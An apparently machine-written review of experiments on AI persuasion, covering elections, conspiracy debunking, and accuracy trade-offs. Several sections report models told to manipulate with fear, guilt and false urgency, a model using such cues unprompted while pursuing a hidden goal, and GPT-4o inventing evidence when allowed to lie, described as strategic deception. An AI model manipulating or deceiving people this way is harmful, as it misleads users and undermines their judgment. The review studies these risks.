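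On political issues, however, conversation isn't always more persuasive than a static message. In two studies on controversial issues in the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The advantage of conversation probably depends on what the static message already contains and on how much the model does with the extra turns.

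### Elections in three countries

Evidence is unusually well suited to countering conspiracy theories because most of them are false and there is plenty of material to rebut them. Elections are a harder test. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, talked with a model assigned at random to argue for one of them, and rated their preference again.

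The reported effect is the gap between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other, so it combines two shifts in opposite directions. If both models were equally persuasive, each would account for half of the gap. A 10-point effect measured this way is therefore a smaller change of mind than a 10-point effect measured against people who heard no argument.

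Among 2,306 participants in the United States, the gap between those who heard the case for Donald Trump and those who heard the case for Kamala Harris was 2.9 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was not huge but substantially more than one would expect from traditional campaign advertisements. The gaps were much larger in Canada (10.0 points, Mark Carney versus Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.9 points, Rafał Trzaskowski versus Karol Nawrocki).

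The largest shift came in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for voting yes ended 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case for voting no. Most participants had probably thought far less about psychedelics than Americans in 2024 had about Trump.

When Lin and colleagues told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 points in Poland. The table compares these drops with the one for conspiracy theories.

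| Experiment | Effect with evidence | Effect without evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, United States (Costello and colleagues) | 10.9 | 3.8 | 65% |
| Election, Canada (Lin and colleagues) | 10.0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Election, Poland (Lin and colleagues) | 9.9 | 2.2 | 78% |

The first row gives changes from before to after, and the other two give differences between opposing conversations, so only the percentages are roughly comparable. Lin and colleagues' standard errors imply an interval of about 1.9 to 6.5 points for the Canadian effect without evidence and −0.2 to 4.6 for the Polish one. Persuasion without evidence therefore had some effect in Canada but may have had none in Poland.

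In the elections, models argued for both candidates, and evidence helped even though there was no correct answer and the supposed facts were not always accurate. These results rule out the explanation that evidence mattered in *Just the Facts* only because the model was arguing for something true.

By contrast, personalisation seemed to matter little. Among Polish participants, the effect was 1.6 points smaller than the baseline when the model did not tailor its argument to them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

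Evidence had a less consistent effect on voting intentions than on ratings of the candidates. In Canada, the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after a conversation that used evidence in his favour and by 2.5 points after one that did not. But in the first round of the Polish election, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in voting intentions between the model that used evidence and the one that avoided it. A yes-or-no intention is a cruder measure than a 100-point scale, so it may miss a real difference.

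Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A warning might weaken an emotional appeal more than an argument, since an appeal to feeling can stop working once a listener notices the intention behind it. The open-aim version of *Just the Facts* cannot settle this because the researchers warned participants only about a model that could use evidence. That warning did not detectably weaken the model's persuasion.

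### When there are few facts to offer

Evidence is scarce in the days after a shocking event, which is also when new conspiracy theories spread. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model could still change minds then. They ran one experiment with 472 people, starting three days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another with 1,042 people about a week after the September 2025 murder of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. The researchers randomly assigned them to a debunking conversation, a list of the known facts, or a conversation about an unrelated subject.

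Compared with the unrelated conversation, the debunking conversation reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's murder. Compared with the list of facts, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point. Facts that did not address a person's particular reasons had little effect, unlike the single tailored message in *Just the Facts*.

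After the Trump shooting, almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman or his motives. The share of the model's sentences that gave facts and logical rebuttals was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. More of its sentences stressed how little was known yet (up 7.2 points), pointed to credible sources (up 6.2) and asked questions that invited reflection (up 5.2). More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model's approach was closer to its usual one, though it wrote more about the harm that conspiracy theories do.

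Even without evidence, this persuasion relied on reasons. Someone told that a gap in the record is not proof of a plot can examine that point and reject it. The no-facts prompt in *Just the Facts* banned that kind of reasoning along with the facts. Together, the studies suggest that a model short of facts can still persuade by reasoning about uncertainty, and that it loses much more of its persuasiveness when it is not allowed to reason at all. The comparison is indirect, because the researchers did not choose these tactics at random and the theories were new rather than well established.

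The effect of about seven points is also only around half the 13-point advantage over the comparison group in the second *Just the Facts* experiment. One likely reason is that evidence was scarce. Another is that people may believe a week-old theory for different reasons than a theory they have held for years.

The debunking conversation affected beliefs about a later event in one experiment but not the other. Two months after the Trump experiment, police charged another man with attempting to kill him. Participants who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan. They had preregistered the Kirk follow-up but not the Trump study, so the null result deserves more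 weight.

### Telling a model to manipulate

A model that argues without evidence is not necessarily manipulative, and none of these experiments told a model to frighten or shame anybody. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues did so with Gemini 3 Pro, in separate experiments on public policy, finance and health with a total of 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

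In the policy experiments, participants rated a national policy from 0 to 100 and then had a conversation of at least five exchanges. In one group, the model had a hidden goal of winning support for the policy or opposition to it, and an instruction to use specific manipulative cues. In another, it had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. The comparison group read one-sided cards.

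Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- a false sense of urgency or scarcity

A language model checked every reply for these cues. The researchers had tested its judgments against thousands of human annotations, but only for policy conversations, so they report cue rates only for those.

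The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when it was told to manipulate. It still did so in 8.8% of replies when it was given only a goal and a reason to hide it, without being told to manipulate. Fear, guilt and maligning others were the most common cues in both groups.

On policy, both versions of the model strengthened or reversed people's views more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, however, the manipulating version strengthened existing preferences more often than the other version did, and in health it reversed them more often.

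Three features of the design could hide a benefit of manipulation in the policy experiments. The most obvious is that the two groups overlapped. Even when instructed to manipulate, the model used none of the cues in about 70% of its replies. If cues appeared independently, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one in 84% of cases with the instruction (1 − 0.697⁵) and in 37% without it (1 − 0.912⁵). Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Either way, some conversations without the instruction were manipulative too, so the experiments compare more manipulation with less, rather than with none.

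The outcome measure was also coarse. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether each person moved further in the model's direction or crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who went from 60 to 62 counted as strengthened, and so did someone who went from 60 to 95. A manipulative model that moved the same people further would look no more effective on this measure.

Pooling the three countries could also hide the effects of guilt, because if it worked in one country and backfired in another, the average might show no effect. Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons across the study.

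### Why manipulation may be stronger than it looks

*Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the election experiments and the Levers study, attributes the models' influence more to an accumulation of factual claims than to psychological manipulation. There is good evidence for the role of factual claims, but the comparison with manipulation goes too far because neither study randomly assigned anyone to a model instructed to manipulate.

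The experiments cover only some of the combinations that such a comparison needs:

| | Little or no manipulative pressure | Strong manipulative pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence allowed | *Just the Facts* and the election experiments; the DeepMind model with only a goal | The DeepMind model with orders to manipulate |
| No evidence | The no-facts versions of *Just the Facts* and the election experiments | No experiment here |

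The empty cell would cover a model that relies on fear, guilt and pressure without offering an argument. People usually have this case in mind when they ask whether manipulation beats honest argument. The top row shows only what happens when a model combines pressure with argument, and even there the DeepMind model used the cues in fewer than a third of its replies.

Models may also be bad at manipulation for reasons that have little to do with whether manipulation works. Developers use post-training to make commercial models honest and considerate, and a single instruction probably does not undo all of it. When Costello and colleagues stopped GPT-4 from using evidence, it wrote about hidden treasure and magic tricks. The prompt had not asked for manipulation, and a human manipulator would be unlikely to choose these topics. A model trained specifically to exploit fear might do much better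 than one following an unfamiliar instruction. These experiments measure how well current models persuade when restricted or redirected in this way, so they do not establish an upper limit on how well manipulation could work.

The setting also limits what a manipulator can exploit. Participants were adults who had agreed to join a study and talked with a stranger once. Akbulut and colleagues did not study personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people, or subjects such as companionship and romance, leaving these for later work. Appeals to guilt are likely to work better when they come from someone whose opinion the listener already cares about.

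The correlations between single cues and changes of mind cannot fill these gaps, because the model chose when to use each cue. In the policy conversations, people moved less toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. But the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who had already rejected its arguments, and attacked politicians mainly with people who already distrusted them.

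Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory. Some may be due to chance, since they tested several cues against several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. To find out whether guilt persuades, researchers would have to randomly assign whether a message appeals to guilt and keep the facts the same in both versions. Fear and each of the other cues would need the same test.

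## Why accuracy falls when models are made more persuasive

Models change more minds when they argue with facts, but many of the supposed facts are wrong. In the Levers study, the models and instructions that persuaded most also tended to produce the highest proportion of inaccurate claims. False claims might persuade people better than true ones, or the methods that make a model more persuasive might also happen to make it less accurate. The evidence better supports the second explanation, though one of the main tests was weak.

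### How accurate the claims were

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. A fact-checking model rated the accuracy of each claim, giving a brief justification and links to any sources it had used. The average rating was 77 out of 100, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

The model's accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88), so the two ranked messages in much the same order. They may still have disagreed about how accurate the messages were, because the correlation would be the same if the model had rated every message ten points lower. The ratings are therefore better for comparing one instruction with another than for establishing that exactly 81% of claims were accurate.

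The correlation may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the 198 test messages so that their accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, whereas most messages in the study were fairly accurate. A message that deserves a score of 80 is easier to distinguish from one that deserves 10 than from one that deserves 70, so the correlation would probably be lower in a random sample.

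Accuracy varied widely between models, and newer and larger models were not always more accurate. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary that covers the Levers study, reports that 15% to 40% of claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a far smaller version of Llama 3.1. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

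### Asking for more facts

The information instruction, which persuaded people most, made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The drop was significantly smaller for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was less persuasive.

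With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher in the later experiment, a difference as large as the instruction's effect on GPT-4o. Comparisons within one experiment are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between experiments.

A lower share of accurate claims doesn't mean that listeners heard fewer true ones. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, taking 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and ten without it as round numbers gives this rough comparison:

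| Instruction | Claims | Share accurate | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 25 | 62% | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Any other | 10 | 78% | 7.8 | 2.2 |

With the information instruction, listeners heard about twice as many true claims and four times as many false ones. These counts do not show which claims listeners remembered and believed, so we cannot tell from them whether listeners ended up better informed.

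Accuracy fell even though the researchers asked for high-quality facts. This may be because a model uses its best-supported facts first and has to use weaker ones when it needs 25. Asking for evidence may also lead to more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. For example, "rents in Leeds rose 11.4% in 2023" includes a city, a year and a figure that could each be wrong, unlike "rents have risen".

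The election experiments by Lin and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that models run out of good facts. In the experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, each of the model's messages was on average 5.6 points more accurate, on a 100-point scale, than the one before. If the model had been running out of good facts, its later messages should have been less accurate. However, the conversations were short, and the system combined GPT-4o with a model from the search company Perplexity, so it may have had more facts to draw on than a model relying only on its training.

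### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Accuracy also fell when Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select replies. They built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, for which they knew how far each participant's attitude had moved. From these it learned to predict how persuasive a conversation would be, given what the two sides had written so far. It then worked alongside the persuading model in each new conversation:

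1. The participant writes a message.
2. The persuading model writes 12 alternative replies, or 20 in the last of the three experiments. The replies differ because language models choose their words partly at random.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each reply added in turn, and predicts how persuasive each version will be.
4. The participant receives the reply with the highest score and never sees the others.
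5. The participant answers, and the process starts again with the chosen reply as part of the conversation.

This method leaves the persuading model unchanged and only discards some of its replies, so it can't produce an argument that the model would never have written. That may be why it helped some models more than others. Among openly available models, it raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. Among commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points from a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model with less variation to select from.

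In the openly available models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers trained the reward model only to predict changes in attitude, so it would give a false reply the same score as a true one that seemed equally persuasive.

A hypothetical example shows how this can lower accuracy without anyone intending it. Suppose three of the 12 replies contain a made-up statistic. A random choice would send one of these three 25% of the time. Now suppose the reward model gives high scores to specific figures, so it always chooses from the six most specific replies. If those six include all three replies with made-up statistics, and each of the six is equally likely to be chosen, the participant will receive a made-up statistic 50% of the time. The rate doubles because replies with specific figures also tend to be the ones with made-up figures.

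### A newer version of the same model

Accuracy also fell between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training.

This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the reward-model experiment, because Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed. The company may have altered many things between August and March, and the change that made the model more persuasive may not be the one that made it less accurate. The result does show that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate in the same update.

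Inaccuracy was also high in the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, which moved attitudes by 15.9 points. According to the preprint, these conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% across the study. The version that *Science* accepted gives 22.5 claims and 30.0%. On the preprint's figures, each of these conversations contained between six and seven false claims on average, compared with about one in an average conversation across the study. Someone who wanted the most persuasive setup would therefore have spread much more false information, even without telling the model to lie.

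### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The errors may be only a by-product of making more claims, so these results do not show that falsehood itself persuades. To test whether it does, Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model, Llama 3.1-405B, to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model given the standard information instruction. The model told to fabricate was 0.73 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .157).

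The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Even if a false claim were one point more persuasive than a true one, the average effect would have risen by only a quarter of a point, which the experiment had little chance of detecting.

The experiment makes it unlikely that this particular instruction increases persuasion, but it can't rule out a large benefit from lying. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to 0.3 points for the instruction's effect on persuasion. The instruction raised the share of false claims by 2.51 points. If persuasion rose linearly with that share, a 0.3-point gain would correspond to a gain of roughly 11 points from replacing every true claim with a false one, which would double the effect of a typical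 conversation.

It is unclear why the instruction had so little effect. The model may have mostly failed to follow it, or may already have been making up many of the same claims under the standard instruction. The fact-checking model may also have missed some fabrications. A plausible statistic attributed to an obscure local survey is hard to refute with a web search, so it might get a middling rating instead of a low one.

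Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted attitude change across all the study's randomly assigned conditions from the average number of inaccurate claims and the average total number of claims. When the total is held constant, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so the analysis compares the persuasive effects of the two. Conditions with more inaccurate claims but the same total were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three experiments.

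This analysis is better evidence than the fabrication test that falsehood accompanies persuasion rather than causing it, because it covers much more variation in accuracy. However, conditions with many claims also tended to have many false ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest advantage for false claims.

The debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues points to the same conclusion. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners had responded only to true claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor.

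The gap between 89% and 75% is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only 13 group averages. The number of accurate claims is also harder to measure than the total number of claims, because each claim must be rated as well as counted, and measurement error weakens any prediction. The finding that true and false claims had similar associations with persuasion is more informative, but nobody randomly assigned which claims were false.

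The results suggest that false claims persuaded people in these experiments about as well as true ones. A method that leads a model to make ten more claims will therefore probably make it more persuasive, even if four of those claims are wrong.

### Listeners rarely noticed

False claims can persuade as well as true ones only if listeners fail to tell them apart. In the debater study, participants rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so differences in accuracy accounted for only about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

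The question was about lying rather than inaccuracy, so someone who noticed an incorrect figure might have thought it an honest mistake and given a low rating for dishonesty. But if many listeners had recognised and discounted the errors, false claims should have been less strongly associated with persuasion than true ones, and they were not.

The setting also made claims difficult to check, because the messages were long and arrived almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting to stop participants from using AI to write their messages, so participants couldn't paste a claim into a search engine. They also had no personal stake in getting the answer right. People about to sign a mortgage might check more carefully, and in a real campaign an opponent or a journalist might point out the errors later.

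David Rand, a senior researcher on both the Levers study and the election experiments, told AIhub that an argument can mislead by omission even when all its claims are accurate (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

### Accuracy and political side

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. On a 0 to 100 accuracy scale, messages for Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower than messages for Kamala Harris. In the standard version of the other experiments, the gap was about 6 points for Karol Nawrocki in Poland and about 2 points for Pierre Poilievre in Canada.

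In the United States, most of the accuracy gap came from the start of the conversation. The regression that Lin and colleagues report implies average accuracy ratings of about 88 for the first pro-Harris message and 53 for the first pro-Trump message. By the fourth message, the ratings had risen to about 92 and 83. The gap shrank from roughly 35 points to 9, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate.

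The researchers then checked whether the gap was specific to their system. They gave 12 other models, including DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several versions of Llama, the opening messages of 400 participants and rated each model's first reply. The pro-Trump replies were again less accurate, by an average of 48.7 points. That gap is larger than the one in the original system's first messages, so the system probably reduced the problem rather than created it.

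Another possibility is that the fact-checking model, a search-based model from Perplexity, was politically biased. To test the model, Lin and colleagues had a version of it rate 207 online articles that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another. They also showed 80 of the messages, with Perplexity's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. For every message, participants on average leaned towards agreeing with the evaluation.

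Neither test is conclusive. Articles differ from a chatbot's campaign messages. The participants saw the evaluation before judging it, which may have influenced them, and their average agreement was only 4.37 on a six-point scale. Still, both results would be hard to reconcile with a bias large enough to produce a 22.5-point gap.

In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", Nature Asia reports. They add that the uneven inaccuracy appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to be truthful. On this view, a model repeats arguments from its training text, so if the arguments for one candidate in that text contain more errors, the model's arguments for that candidate will too.

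This explanation is plausible but untested, and three elections are too few to show whether the problem applies to the political right in general or only to these candidates. The experiment on the Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics found no significant difference in accuracy between the cases for and against, so a model's accuracy does not always differ between the two sides of a political question.

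The less accurate side wasn't clearly more persuasive. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share who said they would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump model. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the two candidates differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of accuracy. But if inaccuracy were a strong advantage, we would expect some sign of it where the accuracy gap was largest.

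### When persuasion and accuracy did not trade off

In some cases, accuracy rose without any loss of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained the openly available models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They used 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. It changed persuasion by 0.26 points, which could be chance (p = .230).

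The result is surprising because the researchers chose the examples for persuasiveness, not accuracy. A likely reason is that many of the examples came from GPT-4o, so the Llama models were imitating a stronger model that made fewer mistakes. If so, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations from a less accurate model might have the opposite effect.

Some models received both fine-tuning and the reward model. The researchers found no sign that fine-tuning weakened the reward model's effect on persuasion. If the two methods' effects add up for accuracy as well as persuasion, a model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than one with neither (2.32 + 0.26). Its share of accurate claims would also be about 2.7 percentage points higher, because the gain from fine-tuning (4.89) would exceed the loss from the reward model (2.22).

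When the researchers gave all the models the same basic training for conversation, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model raised its persuasive effect by 1.83 points, and larger models were reliably more accurate. The relationship did not hold among commercial models, which different companies had post-trained in different ways.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
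|---|---|---|
| Information instruction | +2.29 on average across models | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
| Ten times the computing power, same post-training | +1.83 | Higher |

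A model can also become less persuasive and less accurate at the same time. In the Canadian election experiment, Lin and colleagues told models to avoid facts and evidence. Persuasion fell by more than half, the average accuracy rating fell from about 81 to 76, and the accuracy gap between the two candidates widened from about 2 points to 7. In Poland, the same instruction had no significant effect on accuracy.

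Not all newer models lose accuracy. In the debater study, every model used the information instruction for policy arguments, but some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. As a group, the models were far more persuasive than the humans.

Accuracy therefore tends to fall with particular methods and models, not every time a model is made more persuasive. It falls when developers or campaigners select for persuasion and nothing in the process rewards accuracy. Listeners don't reward it either, because they respond to false claims much as they do to true ones. But none of these comparisons changed accuracy alone. To measure how much persuasiveness a persuader loses by being honest, researchers have to forbid false claims and see how much of the effect remains.

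## Arguing for conspiracy theories with and without permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how much less persuasive a language model is when it isn't allowed to lie. They had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, first with permission to invent evidence and later with instructions to use only accurate claims. The paper came out in January 2026 with three studies, and a July revision added a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996 American participants.

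When OpenAI's GPT-4o was allowed to lie, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Instructing the model to be accurate reduced its effect by about three-fifths when it argued for a theory, but made little difference when it argued against one.

### Why participants were unsure

Earlier debunking experiments recruited people who already believed a theory. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), for example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested whether believers would change their minds if given strong enough evidence. Believers are a poor choice for testing whether a model can also promote a theory, because a belief rating of 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90.

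Costello, Pelrine and colleagues therefore asked each person to describe a theory they could imagine being either true or false, and to give their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model checked that the answer expressed real uncertainty, and anyone who failed got one more try. Participants then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the main analysis kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75.

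The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, so it should have had about equally promising theories to work with in each direction. The theories covered subjects including the Kennedy assassination, 9/11, Covid-19 and election fraud. Participants could send up to ten messages but could stop after two, and then they rated the theory again.

There was no comparison group, so small differences between the two directions mean little. If belief would have fallen by one point anyway, the results understate how much the model raised belief by one point and overstate how much it lowered belief by the same amount.

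The results also apply only to people in the middle of the scale, who were undecided. They don't show whether a model could convince a firm sceptic or make a believer more certain.

### When the model could lie

In Study 1, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed. Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to lie whichever side it took. Study 3 also used standard GPT-4o, but the instructions required it to be truthful.

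| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Mostly removed | Standard | Standard |
| Permission to lie | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory (points) | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.55 |
| Fall in belief when the model argued against it (points) | 12.1 | 12.9 | 10.98 |
| Average accuracy when arguing for (0–100) | 70 | 77 | 90 |
| Average accuracy when arguing against (0–100) | 79 | 89 | 91 |

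When the model was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory did slightly better in Study 1 and slightly worse in Study 2. Neither gap is large enough to matter, given the possible drift. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that true conclusions had no inherent persuasive advantage over false ones in these conditions.

Despite its standard safeguards, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories when told to. Its claims were more accurate than the modified version's, whether it argued for or against the theories, and it was about as persuasive. In separate tests from 2025, GPT-4o and several rival models also nearly always agreed to argue for conspiracy theories.

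The equal results do not show that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because most of the model's claims were accurate even when it argued for a theory. In Study 1, 19.7% of its claims scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy when it argued for a theory, compared with 10.0% when it argued against one. Conversations averaged about 40 claims across the first three studies, so a typical participant in Study 1 would have seen roughly eight clearly false claims if the model argued for the theory, or four if it argued against it.

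Although the averages were similar, very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a theory.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes, though they did not test how long the changes lasted. The larger shifts may have occurred because one good explanation can remove a person's main ground for suspicion, whereas evidence for a plot that never happened is seldom conclusive. Participants' initial beliefs might also have contributed. If more of them began in the upper half of the permitted range, belief had more room to fall than to rise.

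Some people responded more to arguments in one direction than the other. In all three original studies, people with a generally conspiratorial outlook responded less to arguments against a theory, relative to arguments for one. Trust in AI made no consistent difference, although in *Just the Facts* people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more. Political views mattered in Study 1 but not in the next two.

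The conversations also affected beliefs about conspiracies in general. Before and after the conversation, participants answered a 15-item questionnaire about secret plots by governments and other powerful groups. Their scores rose slightly if the model had argued for their theory and fell slightly if it had argued against it.

### Ratings of the misleading model

In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory better than the one that argued against it. They judged its arguments stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They did not see it as noticeably more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more among people the model had tried to mislead.

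A pooled result in the paper also appears to show the reverse, but this is probably a mistake in how the paper presents the comparison. About half the participants in each study heard each side, so combining studies that all favour one side cannot produce an average that favours the other. The model arguing for the theory still had a slight advantage in Study 3, and the revised paper's abstract again reports that participants found it more informative and collaborative. The pooled result could be correct only if Study 4 strongly reversed the pattern, and the abstract does not indicate that it did.

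The experiments don't explain why people preferred the misleading model. It may have seemed more collaborative because it supported an idea participants had raised themselves, while the other model had to tell them their suspicion was unfounded. Evidence for an obscure theory may also be newer to most people than the official account. No one could have told from these ratings that the model was misleading people.

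### Correcting the false claims

After the second rating, everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction. An on-screen message explained that the AI might have given false or misleading information, and participants answered questions to show they had understood. They then had another conversation, with a model that had the full transcript of the first and instructions to identify the specific false claims and correct each one in detail. In Study 1, the modified version of GPT-4o that had misled people also wrote the corrections.

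Participants then rated their theory a third time. On average, they believed it less than they had at the start, so the correction more than reversed the increase, at least for the few minutes the study covered.

This is encouraging, but the correction had advantages that are rare outside an experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI had been misleading, which gave participants a reason to lower their rating before they heard any new evidence. The correcting model also had access to the exact claims each person had heard. Someone who has a misleading conversation with an AI at home might not hear a correction for weeks, if ever, and whoever offers one probably won't have the transcript.

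The result also can't show whether any effect of the deception remained after the correction. People who heard both the false case and the correction may believe a theory less than they did at first, but more than if they had heard only the correction. Checking this would require another group that received the same correction without the misleading conversation.

Nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them immediately and did not follow up with participants. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* reported that the fall in belief in the 2024 study of believers persisted for two months. Beliefs that a model has raised may not last as long. In the Levers study, changes in policy attitudes had shrunk by more than half after a month.

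### The truthfulness instruction

In Study 3, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to be as persuasive as it could, but to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and not to lie or invent evidence. They gave it the same instruction whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory.

The model mostly followed its instructions. Its average accuracy when arguing for a theory rose from 77 in Study 2 to 90, almost the same as when it argued against one. This makes the experiment far more informative than the Levers study's attempt to get a model to fabricate, which barely changed the accuracy of the model's claims.

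The rise in accuracy also suggests that many of the earlier falsehoods did not come from simple ignorance, since GPT-4o could evidently avoid them when instructed to. Its behaviour therefore fits Jones and Bergen's definition of strategic deception.

With the instruction in place, arguing for a theory raised belief by 4.55 points, 62% less than in Study 2. Arguing against one lowered belief by 10.98 points, which was not significantly different from the drops in the earlier studies.

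The effect of arguing for a theory was smaller because GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory in some conversations, and its arguments were less persuasive in the rest.

GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers identified these cases with an automatic grader from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025), which tests whether models attempt to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. The grader judges whether a reply tries to move the user towards the assigned position, and it agreed with human judgments 84% of the time.

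An error rate of 16% could be a serious problem when the refusal rate is 14.8%, but two results suggest that most of the refusals were real. The grader found almost no refusals when GPT-4o argued against theories, so it was not simply mislabelling one reply in seven as a refusal. And in the conversations it labelled as refusals, belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points (95% interval 7.8 to 21.0), about as much as in an ordinary debunking conversation.

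Belief fell because the model seldom just declined to help. In the 60 of these conversations that the researchers read, GPT-4o often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it presented accurate facts. This is a little puzzling, because the paper also says that a conversation was counted as a refusal based only on how the grader judged the first reply. Either some first replies were already half-hearted, or the researchers chose the 60 conversations using a broader definition of refusal. If the model also changed sides later in other conversations, 14.8% may be an underestimate.

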